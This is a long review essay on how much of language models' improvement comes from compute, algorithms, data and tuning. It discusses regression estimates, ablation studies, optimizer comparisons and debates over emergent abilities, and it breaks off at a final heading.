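Later models have generally been trained with more compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that compute grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, and so did the time horizon, the length of task that AI systems can complete at a given success rate. If every model lay exactly on these trends, compute alone, time alone or any mixture of the two would fit the data equally well. Separating the two effects therefore depends on models that are off the trend, such as a small model released late in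 the period, and these may be unusual in other ways. They also assume that spending on compute speeds up the discovery of better methods. If it does, part of the improvement that a regression assigns to methods is indirectly due to compute.

Developers also choose how much compute to give each model, and the quality of their methods probably affects that choice. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed how this distorts the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, who had assumed that all developers are equally good at any given date. In a simplified version of their model that considers only data, the calculation is

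rate of progress = yearly fall in log loss at constant data ÷ effect of data on log loss

If developers with better methods also train on more data, some of the improvement from their methods looks like an effect of the data. This makes the denominator too large and the estimated rate of progress too low. If they instead train on less data because they need less to stay ahead, the denominator is too small and the estimate is too high.

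Whitfill thinks the 2024 study could have overestimated or underestimated progress, but one comparison suggests an overestimate. The exponent for data was about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the method stays fixed, but about 0.04 in the study. Taken at face value, the difference would mean the study overstated progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The study attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data.

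His simulations show that even moderate selection can distort the estimate. He used the actual release dates and dataset sizes, and set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% when the correlation between a developer's methods and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much developers differ, which he had to assume. Ho accepts in Epoch AI's essay that the criticism is potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

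The later studies deal with only part of this problem. Comparing models within a LLaMA generation removes differences in recipe, but the comparison covers just twelve models from one company. The developer terms in the 2026 regression remove lasting differences between companies but not differences among a company's own recipes, which the 41-fold spread within companies suggests are large. If companies use their best recipes for their largest training runs, the slope of 0.79 overstates the effect of compute.

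### What the compute figures leave out

Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, makes compute hard to count. An early example in Epoch AI's essay is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. The data usually include only the small model's compute, so the teacher's contribution looks like greater efficiency. Ho, Denain and their co-authors excluded distilled models for this reason. Mertens and his co-authors kept them, and list teacher models as a possible part of a company's "secret sauce". Microsoft's 60-fold advantage may come partly from this uncounted compute, because its Phi models were trained largely on text written by other models.

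Compute used in post-training is even harder to count, because few developers publish the figure. Many of the models in the 2026 study are fine-tuned versions of the same base models. The leaderboard that supplied most of the data has 770 models built on just 211 base models for which Mertens and his co-authors found the amount of training data. Each version normally has the same compute figure as its base model, so differences between versions of one base model can't be attributed to compute, however much their developers used to fine-tune them.

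The part of the improvement that compute doesn't explain resembles the Solow residual in economics. In 1957 Robert Solow estimated how much of the growth in American output came from more capital and labour, and attributed the rest to technical change, though the rest also included anything he had measured badly or not at all. In language models, the remainder can include better algorithms, cleaner data, distillation, fine-tuning aimed at the test, contamination and errors in the compute estimates. Ho and colleagues said in 2024 that their method could not separate better data from better use of data. Calling the whole remainder "algorithmic progress" attributes it to a mechanism that the regression has not identified.

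### The frontier and the cost of a fixed capability

The right-hand column of the table above shows the opposite of the frontier result. Among major developers, the least compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Compute can't explain this improvement, because the later models used less of it. Shared progress and the developers' own advantages contributed about equally.

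Both results follow from the same equation. The frontier comparison measures how the best score rose while developers used far more compute, so it attributes most of the improvement to compute. The other comparison holds the score nearly constant and measures how the compute needed to reach it fell, so that reduction must come entirely from something else. A company deciding whether to buy more chips needs the frontier comparison, while someone who wants to know how soon a small group could train a model with today's capabilities needs the comparison at a fixed score.

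Measuring the fall in training compute needed to pass a threshold also has problems. Looking for the model that passes with the least compute selects unusually efficient models, and more extreme ones turn up as more models are released. It also favours models whose compute figure is too low. For example, Nvidia made Minitron 4B by trimming a larger model and training the result to imitate it. Its compute figure of about 10^21.4 FLOP corresponds to training a model of that size on roughly 100 billion tokens, so it almost certainly leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

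Comparisons between a few models can also give absurd rates of efficiency improvement. Epoch AI's essay mentions that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve 244-million-fold in a year. The rate measured over a longer period is much lower. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

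The estimated pace of progress also depends on the choice of threshold. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Epoch AI's earlier work on image recognition, the estimate could vary about tenfold between easy and difficult thresholds. Old methods might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach the hardest thresholds, so better algorithms accounted for nearly all of the estimated improvement there.

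### After March 2025

The 2026 study's data end in March 2025. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no figures for the compute used while answering. When they included these models, training compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

The next big release, GPT-5, fits the frontier result poorly. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, it used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025, while GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. Training compute can't account for any of that rise, which was about as large as a typical year's progress. Compute used to answer questions may account for some of it, since GPT-5 was scored using extended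 reasoning.

Ho's own best guess in 2026, with post-training included, was that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50 times. Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on where in that range the true rate falls. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more chips or more human researchers. They did so in 49% of the simulations overall, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

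## Which changes in training method made models more efficient?

A regression can estimate the size of the remainder, but researchers have to train models with and without each method to find out which ones produced it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. At the scale of their experiments, they found less than a tenfold gain.

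### What the small experiments recovered

Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and put back one older component at a time. They measured how much more compute each altered version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, a target every version could meet.

| Newer method | Older method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block's computation | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
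| AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a nonlinear function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, which normalises without subtracting the mean | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

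They also built a "Retro" transformer that reversed all of these changes except the optimiser. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They found a similar shortfall when they compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before. The same calculation predicts a factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9.

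Their explanation is that old and new parts fit together badly. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping only the engine exaggerates how much engines have improved. This is plausible, but the shortfall is less certain than it looks. The prediction of 21.7 already includes the 3.55, so the second comparison mostly repeats the first. The 1.33 also comes from curves fitted across several model sizes, while individual training runs gave 2.7, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55.

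Some changes are hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies. The estimated efficiency gains were about 3-fold for better data, 1.6-fold for better tokenisers and 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, which send each token through only a few of the network's many sub-networks. With these included, the total gain at small scale is about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

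### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the missing gain appears only at larger scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to the best loss L that each design reached with compute C:

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 / C^0.067

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 / C^0.093

The 1.9 is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have. Because the transformer has the larger exponent, its loss falls faster as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

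Setting the two losses equal gives the transformer's advantage over an LSTM trained with compute C:

advantage ≈ C^0.28 / 4,200

The exponent 0.28 is 1 − 0.067/0.093, so each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the advantage. With these rounded constants, the advantage is a factor of about 7 at 10^16 FLOP and about 50 at 10^19 FLOP. An earlier study had estimated a factor of 20 to 50 at roughly that scale. The improvement is a scale-dependent gain, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain changes with training compute, so no single number can describe it.

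Later refinements to the transformer had little effect on the scaling exponent, which was 0.089 for the Retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The choice between AdamW and plain gradient descent also made little difference. The advantage that grows with scale therefore seems to come from the transformer itself.

The second scale-dependent change corrected how developers divided compute between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla work recommended increasing both in equal proportion instead. Gundlach and colleagues used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to calculate how much extra compute the older rule required, without training any models. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training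 compute in 2023, Kaplan's rule gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens. A run that balanced model size and data would reach the same loss with 3.7 times less compute.

This calculation uses the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally published. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the same steps give a factor of about 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that it's unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's rule.

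Their reconstruction for 2023 has three parts:

- a factor of 352 from replacing the LSTM with a transformer trained by Kaplan's rule
- a factor of 3.7 from rebalancing model size and data
- a factor of 2.6 from all the smaller changes, most of it the twofold gain from mixture of experts that they took from other studies

Together, these changes produce a gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that gain, and the transformer alone for 72%. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930-fold, which still appears in Gundlach and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract. The total fell by about half between versions, but the share from scale-dependent changes barely changed.

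### Is that progress in method or in scale?

A scale-dependent gain can't be credited to either the method or compute alone. By these estimates, a developer who trained an LSTM with 2023's compute would have wasted nearly all of it, and one who trained a transformer with only enough compute for a very small model would have gained less than tenfold in efficiency.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 analysis by Steven Byrnes, gives an example of how this can distort a regression. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025's scale than at 2018's. If developers adopted the transformer in 2018 and then only added compute, the method would appear to have improved tenfold by 2025, even though nobody had changed it. Byrnes concludes that the fast rate of progress Ho and colleagues estimated is mostly an artefact of this kind.

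A commenter on his post made the good objection that, after 2018, Ho and colleagues' data include many models trained at different dates with similar amounts of compute. If the later models were no better, the regression should have shown no progress. The artefact would then come mainly from comparisons with the earlier LSTMs, although the close link between compute and release date still makes the estimate noisy.

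The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method serves as the reference. In a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, the efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. The advantage over an ordinary transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, stays at about twofold, so the rate of progress relative to that reference is zero. Extrapolating the 63% rate may therefore correctly predict how far future models will outperform an LSTM, but it doesn't show how far they will outperform today's models.

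If most efficiency gains depend on scale, developers with small budgets have benefited much less from them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, better methods may have given only a 20-fold gain over the period. That is less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that ten years of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would give. Small developers would also find it harder to discover such methods, because a method that works well at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed the literature, ran some small tests, and similarly concluded that the largest algorithmic advances have historically needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

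### How far can the curves be extended?

The transformer's measured advantage grew from 7.9 to 29, but the factor of 352 is extrapolated from models thousands of times smaller than those it describes. Ho, commenting on the earlier version in Epoch AI's essay, called it a heroic extrapolation over five orders of magnitude of compute. He also pointed out that the scale-dependence might itself change with scale, since the two curves may not keep their slopes.

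Small errors in the slopes have large effects when extrapolated that far. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total throughout this range, so the finding that progress came mainly from a few large changes is more robust than the estimate of 3,360.

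The LSTM's training conditions add to the uncertainty. All the models trained on passages of only 128 tokens, which probably favoured the LSTM, since a transformer's direct access to earlier tokens should matter more in long texts. But the LSTM's gradient reached back only 32 tokens, which may have hurt its performance.

The smaller refinements might also help larger models more. A commenter in *We run out of data in 2028-2031*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, notes that the nanoGPT project got about a tenfold improvement from changes he considers basically the same. But that project, a public effort to speed up the training of a 124-million-parameter model, also adopted a new optimiser and faster attention code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

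In the same discussion, a co-author of the paper says its two main results would hold even if the total were ten times too high or too low. The first is that much of the apparent algorithmic gain requires scale. This result still depends on the measured exponents, and therefore on how well the experimenters tuned each design. The second is that scale-dependence makes the usual way of measuring progress behave strangely, which follows mathematically whenever exponents differ.

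### Better data as the rival explanation

Every model in these experiments was trained on the same web corpus, so none of the 3,360-fold gain can come from better data. However, Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data explains a large part of what researchers call algorithmic progress. His main example is that Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 (2023), although he considers their architectures and training set-ups practically identical. He thinks the difference is that Llama 2 was trained mostly on unselected web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions close to what benchmarks test.

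Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence. His example also confounds data selection with compute, because Qwen3's dataset was larger as well as better selected. But he proposes a proper test, which is to train models with every combination of old and new recipes and old and new data, using the same compute.

Dwarkesh Patel and Han published such an experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, in September 2026. They chose one public training recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which a trained classifier had filtered from a far larger web scrape. They trained all 49 combinations at one compute budget, and also measured how scores rose as compute increased from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. All runs used the same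 tokeniser and context length.

Loss isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different corpora, so Patel and Han compared scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tasks. At the largest budget, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and better recipes gave a gain of 3.7.

Patel and Han also found that adding an effect for the recipe to an effect for the corpus explained 88% of the variation in scores, and concluded that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent. The gains look less independent when measured in compute. Independent gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to 44-fold, but the two changes together improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Better data and better recipes may partly replace each other, or the gap may reflect the shape of the curves relating scores to compute. They trained each of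 the 49 combinations only once, so interaction between recipe and corpus can't be separated from noise in the remaining 12% of the variation.

The results also depend on what OLMES tests. The Pile is a later corpus than OpenWebText, but models trained on it scored worse. It contains scientific papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code. Patel and Han think that little of this material helps with multiple-choice questions in everyday English, and they expect that tests of coding or problem-solving would have given quite different numbers. "Better data" here partly means data that more closely resembles the test, which is Millidge's point.

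These results don't contradict those of Gundlach and colleagues, because each study leaves out the other's main cause. Patel and Han's earliest recipe is already a transformer, and they searched for the best balance of model size and data at every budget, so their comparison excludes both of the large scale-dependent changes. Gundlach and colleagues held the data fixed and measured loss on it, so their comparison excludes the effect of changing the data. Both studies cover the smaller changes in recipe and found single-digit gains from them.

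For the same reason, the paper by Gundlach and colleagues is poor evidence for or against the importance of data. Ho and colleagues also measured loss, and better data may raise benchmark scores far more than it lowers the loss on a fixed text. So although one commenter in the LessWrong discussion noted that the earlier version of the paper explained all but a factor of 3 of Ho and colleagues' estimate with algorithms, this doesn't show that data contributed little to capabilities. The co-author agreed that the work can't settle how much data contributed.

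Neither study shows how much data matters at the frontier. Patel and Han suspect it matters less there, because a small model can learn only so much, while a large one can absorb mediocre text along with the good. Large models also need so much text that strict filtering would force developers to repeat the same documents many times. Recipes may matter more at the frontier, because many improvements mainly keep large training runs from failing, which helps small models little. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which most older web corpora were within a factor of 3 of one another, although the researchers who made the comparison claimed a tenfold gain for their own new corpus. In Epoch AI's essay, Ho gives one reason to favour data at the frontier, which is that capabilities kept improving over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent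 methods can't easily explain that improvement.

Byrnes tried to combine all these causes in a single example. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and nanochat, a small public project, can now train a comparable model for $73. Byrnes divides this 600-fold saving into a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for code better fitted to the hardware and 8 for better data. He guessed these factors, choosing them to be plausible and to multiply to the right total. Patel and Han's experiment later also found a larger gain from data than from recipes.

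The replies to Byrnes show how hard it is to make such a division from published models. One commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six innovations, while recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use dozens of others. A co-author replied that the paper covers only the years up to 2023. The commenter also pointed out that Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023 to reach the same score on a common-sense test, although its published description includes no algorithm that obviously explains this. Byrnes answered that Gopher had about 20 times as much text from books. Nobody has trained Gopher's recipe on the other models' data, so it is unclear whether the data explains the difference.

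Even a complete set of experiments would not settle whether some improvements should count as better data or better algorithms. A program selected FineWeb-Edu, the corpus used to train nanochat, from ordinary web pages. Patel and Han's method would count an improvement in such a filter as better data, but as another commenter observed, the filter is itself an algorithm. A developer can still use their experiment to estimate how much improvement to expect from a new corpus and how much from a new recipe.

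### Better tuning as the rival explanation

Byrnes assumed that, apart from Kaplan's mistake, developers had always used nearly optimal hyperparameters. That is doubtful, at least for the baselines in research papers, and a poorly tuned baseline can make almost any new method look good.

The problem is old, and it explains why a well-tuned LSTM beat newer designs in Melis, Dyer and Blunsom's *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017). Stephen Merity and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017), using a different optimiser and a more standard LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues based their own LSTM largely on the settings that Melis and his co-authors found.

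At least eight papers have claimed that a new optimiser trains language models about twice as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that many of these papers had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3. For a model of about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made AdamW nearly twice as fast, enough to account for the entire claimed speedup.

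They then compared AdamW with ten other optimisers on equal terms. For each optimiser, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any value that noticeably lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data, then retuned only the sensitive hyperparameters for six more. The best settings differed widely between optimisers. For example, Lion worked best with a weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters) of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1. Giving every optimiser the same settings would therefore have been unfair too.

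No other optimiser tested was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The fastest were optimisers such as Muon and Soap, which treat each matrix of weights as a whole instead of adjusting every parameter separately. Their speedup over AdamW fell from 1.3 or 1.4 times at about 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, Muon had a slightly better loss than AdamW but did no better on benchmarks, averaging 66.98% to AdamW's 67.15%. A fitted curve predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

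The gain seems to shrink as models grow, but tuning may explain that decline too. A full search for the best settings at 1.2 billion parameters took too much compute, so Wen and colleagues predicted the settings from smaller models and checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) describes experiments that instead used fixed rules to adjust the learning rate and weight decay to model width. In those experiments, Muon, Soap and a third matrix-based optimiser stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The two studies agree on the gain in small models but disagree on whether it shrinks with scale or only appears to because the settings became worse as the models grew.

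The same doubt applies to the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM. Lourie and colleagues, whose models were similar in size to those of Gundlach and colleagues, needed 256 hyperparameter configurations at each size to get an accurate scaling law, and the law was still imprecise with 64. Tuning mattered more than any other choice they tested, including how to count parameters. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths, in short runs on 5% of the normal data, and kept the other hyperparameters fixed.

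Their transformer exponent of 0.093 lies within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that an independent study had found, but they found very little earlier work to compare with their LSTM results. Poor tuning could bias the LSTM's exponent in either direction. If it hurt the smallest LSTMs most, as Lourie and colleagues' findings about small models suggest, the measured curve would be too steep, and the transformer's advantage would grow faster than measured. If it hurt the larger ones most, the advantage would grow more slowly than measured, or perhaps not at all.

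Even thorough tuning doesn't make distant extrapolation reliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted several scaling laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, where each depended mainly on its estimate of the loss an ideal predictor would still have. This affected their comparison of transformers that normalise before each block's computation with those that normalise after it. Normalising first was better at every size they tested. The fits predict that it stays ahead if both designs share the same ideal loss, but that normalising afterwards eventually overtakes it if each design can have its own.

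The same comparison casts doubt on the largest gain in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, the factor of 1.87 for normalising first. Lourie and colleagues found the older arrangement much harder to tune, and tried about four times as many configurations for it at the two smaller sizes. Gundlach and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, usually over three values, so part of their 1.87 may reflect the older arrangement being more sensitive to its settings. A developer who can run only a few trials would still benefit from the change, but partly because good settings are easier to find, not just because the network learns more efficiently with them.

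## Do abilities that appear suddenly at scale need their own explanation?

Some abilities don't seem to follow the smooth curve used in the estimates so far, on which more compute always gives somewhat better performance. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected tasks on which models did no better than guessing up to a certain scale, after which scores rose sharply. They called these abilities emergent because researchers could not easily have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. Their examples included GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, and MMLU.

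If a sudden jump in ability reflects a sudden change in the model, "more scale" does not fully explain it. Something must have happened in the larger network that did not happen in a slightly smaller one, and a smooth scaling law for the loss does not identify what it was.

### A jump that comes from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a wholly correct answer counts, the expected score is p^10.

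| Accuracy per token | Answers wholly right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its tokens are correct, and errors are independent. Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than 3 points to the score, but the smaller rise from 0.8 to 0.95 lifts it from about 11% to 60%. On a graph, the ability looks absent and then suddenly present. If per-token accuracy is the probability that the model gives to each correct token, the same jump corresponds to a fall in loss from 0.22 to 0.05.

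A sharp rise in a score therefore doesn't require a sharp change in the network. The gain is still real for anyone who needs the whole answer, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. The gradual improvement in per-token accuracy also still needs an explanation.

This explanation also doesn't cover every case. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Schaeffer and his co-authors found that about 8% of the sharply improving tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, stayed emergent. MMLU is also hard to explain this way because its answers are single letters, so there is no string of tokens over which errors could multiply. Accuracy on MMLU does have a threshold, because a model gets credit only if it ranks the right letter first. Schaeffer and his co-authors suggested avoiding such thresholds with the Brier score, which measures the squared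 difference between the probabilities a model assigns and the correct answer. But *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports that the jump on MMLU remains under the Brier score.

### Practice at the test's format

Their own explanation is that some models have been trained more than others on the kind of task in the test. They call this *training on the test task*. For example, a developer might add multiple-choice questions to the pre-training data or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. Unlike contamination, this kind of training doesn't require any test question to appear in the training data.

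Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, because developers began to report such practices around then, and fitted this equation:

accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × newer

C is pre-training compute, c is the point where scores begin to rise above chance, and "newer" is 1 for the later models and 0 for the rest. The coefficient θ is therefore the newer models' advantage at equal compute, which was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

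They then fine-tuned every model on the same data and tested it again. The data included about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The difference between newer and older models shrank to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. It shrank mostly because the older models improved, including some that had previously scored no better than chance.

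The researchers also tested the suspected cause by adding it alone to the older models. They fine-tuned some copies of these models and left others untouched. The fine-tuned copies scored about 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' original lead. Giving both groups the full fine-tuning removed the difference again.

Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, help to rule out memorised test questions as the reason newer models score higher. Models normally receive these questions without a list of options, and researchers check which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format, but they led by 11 to 12 points when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats. The newer models' lead on MMLU also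 almost disappeared without the list of options, which suggests that they were better at multiple choice and did not know more.

Practice also made the jump appear at a smaller scale. Before fine-tuning, the older models began to rise above chance on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, they did so at 5.6 × 10^20, about 23 times less compute. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation before fine-tuning and 95% after. The scale at which an ability "emerges" therefore depends partly on the training data, and the smaller models had more of the ability than their scores showed.

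The case is weaker for mathematics than for multiple choice. Hundreds of thousands of mathematics examples can teach a model both mathematics and the test's format, so equal scores after this training don't show that the older models were equally good at mathematics before it. Zhang and colleagues found a continued rise on hard mathematics problems, but their models had not all received the same post-training, so the rise could come from better base models or from better mathematical training afterwards.

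Some of the "shared progress" that Mertens and colleagues estimated from MMLU-Pro scores may also come from practice with the test format, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that training on the test task affects scores on that benchmark too.

### Does an ability appear at a certain loss?

Compute and model size may also be the wrong variables to plot abilities against. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, argue that an ability appears once pre-training loss falls below a threshold, whatever the model's size. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, report a similar pattern in saved versions of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Scores for all three began to improve at a consistent pre-training loss. Fine-tuning could shift that point. On CoLA,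 which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, fine-tuning on all the available data shifted it so far that even the earliest saved versions had passed it.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, investigated what determines the relation between loss on ordinary text and loss on a test. They used more than 6,000 saved versions of models, some of which they trained themselves, and fitted this formula for each training set-up:

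test loss = K × (text loss − E₁)^k + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the set-up could reach on the text and on the test, and K and k describe the curve relating the two losses. The researchers then changed one part of the set-up at a time and retrained from scratch. If the new models fell on the old curve, the change had not affected how loss on the text relates to loss on the test.

Changing the pre-training data moved the curve a lot, and even removing duplicate documents from a corpus shifted it slightly. Changing the tokeniser usually made little difference, and model size, context length and optimiser settings made almost none. Most surprisingly, the curve also hardly moved when Mamba replaced a transformer, even though Mamba processes text very differently, by carrying forward a summary of what it has read.

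With the data fixed, a better architecture improves a model mostly by lowering its loss. This supports comparing designs by loss on one corpus, as Gundlach and colleagues did, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test LSTMs. It also means that a loss threshold measured on one corpus may not hold on another.

Their results concern the loss on correct answers, not the share of answers a model gets right. Mamba never beat chance on the harder version of ARC, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the formula throughout. A smooth relation between two losses is therefore compatible with a jump in accuracy. A loss threshold makes size alone an unlikely explanation, because a smaller model that reaches the same loss on the same data should have the same ability. But the threshold doesn't explain what the network learns as it crosses it.

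### The same model trained hundreds of times

Most graphs of emergence show one training run at each model size. Zhao and colleagues instead trained up to 250 copies of a small transformer at each size, with the same data and settings but different random seeds. The seed determines a network's initial parameters and the order of its training examples.

In the main experiment, the networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. The smallest networks all failed. At many larger sizes, runs had either high or low accuracy, with few in between. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually.

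If training runs succeed or fail depending on their random seed, a graph of scores can jump even when the odds of success change slowly with model size. Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and the chance of success rises from 40% to 60% between two sizes. The average score rises from 39% to 56%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. A researcher who trains one network at each size may see a sudden breakthrough, a steady rise or a decline, depending on the seeds.

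Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, and the runs still split into two groups, so strict marking does not explain the split. This is evidence against the view that a suitable metric smooths out every jump. The results also complicate the original claim about emergence. Successful runs appeared abruptly once networks had at least three layers or two attention heads per layer (the units that let a transformer draw on earlier tokens), but most runs still failed at those sizes. The size at which a single run succeeds can therefore be much larger than the minimum needed.

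Pre-training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so for MMLU, researchers used a cheaper substitute. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, to random values, then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU-style questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% questions, nearly all copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored close to zero because they failed to give a valid letter. With 10%, some copies still scored near zero, while others reached the 25% expected from guessing or did better. Above 20%, every copy scored around chance or higher. A model three times larger did so consistently with only 10%.

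Like the fine-tuning results, these results show that practice can make up for some scale. The ability that appears suddenly is mostly the ability to answer in the right format, so the results are weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning. Relearning a damaged output layer may also differ from learning the task during pre-training.

The paper's February 2026 revision also reports a third experiment, which tested grammar in networks trained from scratch. The networks had to turn statements into questions, but their training examples fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler rule based on word order. With three layers, scores clustered around 70% because the networks applied neither rule consistently. The extra capacity of six layers made the networks more consistent but not always correct, with most runs scoring 100% and some scoring 0%.

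In this experiment and in the addition task, networks that have the ability differ in a distinct way from networks that lack it. A complete explanation of those jumps has to include what the successful networks learned and why larger networks learn it more often.

### Why do larger models learn more at all?

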